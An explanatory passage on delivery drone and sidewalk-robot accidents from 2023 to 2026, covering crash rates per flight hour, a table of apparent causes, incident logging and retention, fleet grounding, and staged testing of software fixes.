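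Most safety targets are set per flight hour, not per delivery. If each delivery took 15 minutes of flying, the middle row would mean one known crash per 91,000 hours. That rate looks low next to SORA's level IV limit of one loss of control per 10,000 hours, but at 6,000 deliveries a day it would still mean a crash into a building about every two months. Unplanned landings in empty fields would add to the number of failures. DroneXL (2025) refers to "a string of unplanned landings" by Amazon's drones before the Waco strike.

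The Chicago figures have the same problem. By December 2025, residents had filed 350 reports with the campaign to pause the city's robot pilot. Nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how far the robots had traveled, and a petition's website attracts people who dislike the robots. Coco reports a distance of more than a million miles but counts only crashes into bus shelters. Someone with both the mileage and a complete list of collisions, blocked ramps and emergency stops could settle much of the argument.

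### What caused these accidents

This table sorts ten drone and sidewalk-robot incidents from 2023 to 2026 by apparent cause. The two crashes at Tolleson count as one incident, as do the two at Pendleton.

| Apparent cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The machine hit an obstacle it should have avoided | Tolleson, Waco, Huntington Woods, Serve's bus shelter, Coco's bus shelter |
| On-board software misjudged height or a person's movement | Pendleton (2024), West Hollywood |
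| A deployment error sent several robots the same way | Coco's blocked sidewalk in Chicago |
| Unknown or disputed | Richardson, Arizona State University |

Nobody has publicly blamed any of the ten accidents on a lost connection. Six involved a wrong decision on board, if flying or driving into an undetected object counts as a wrong decision. Coco's bus shelter accident isn't among the six because a remote operator chose the route.

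Finding zero cases out of ten doesn't show that lost connections are harmless, because the true share could still be as high as a quarter. The sample is also skewed, because a drone that loses its link and lands safely rarely makes the news, and reporters seldom learn whether a link was working. The table is better evidence that having the computers on board isn't enough, since a machine can miss a cable whether it is connected to the network or independent of it.

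### From a log to an update

Engineers can find the cause of an accident only if the machine kept the right data. The log should include sensor readings, software versions, the state of the communication link, and every command with its sender and time. Engineers could then tell whether a person or the software ordered a robot to reverse.

Keeping every recording indefinitely is impractical. A robot that records 5 megabytes a second for ten hours produces 180 gigabytes a day, and a fleet of 2,000 would produce 360 terabytes. Operators can overwrite old data and save only the few minutes around each bump or hard stop. But a robot that never detected a pedestrian may not register the bump, so the operator also needs to save data when someone phones to complain. Keeping all recordings for two days would make this possible, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of everyone on the sidewalk.

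The operator then has to decide how much of the fleet to ground. A cracked motor mount affects drones with the same part, a software fault affects every machine on that version, and a new crane affects one area. If the cause is unknown, the safest choice is to ground every machine that could share it, then release machines as the evidence rules them out. Grounding them can be expensive, but waiting can lead to more crashes. If a hidden fault crashed one flight in 10,000, a fleet making 6,000 flights a day would average 0.6 crashes a day until someone grounded it. The person with the authority to ground the fleet shouldn't also be responsible for delivery targets.

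A repair needs testing against the accident that prompted it and against the cases the old software handled well. The operator can then release it to a few machines. Twenty robots working ten hours a day log 1,400 hours in a week. If robots on the old software braked hard for a person once every 50 hours, the operator would expect about 28 hard stops that week, and 56 would be a clear sign of trouble. Injuries are too rare to use this way, because a rise from one to two per million hours would almost certainly go unnoticed in a week.

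Hard stops can also become less frequent because the robots are failing to detect people and so don't brake for them. Before the wider release, human reviewers should check a sample of the video for pedestrians the new software missed.
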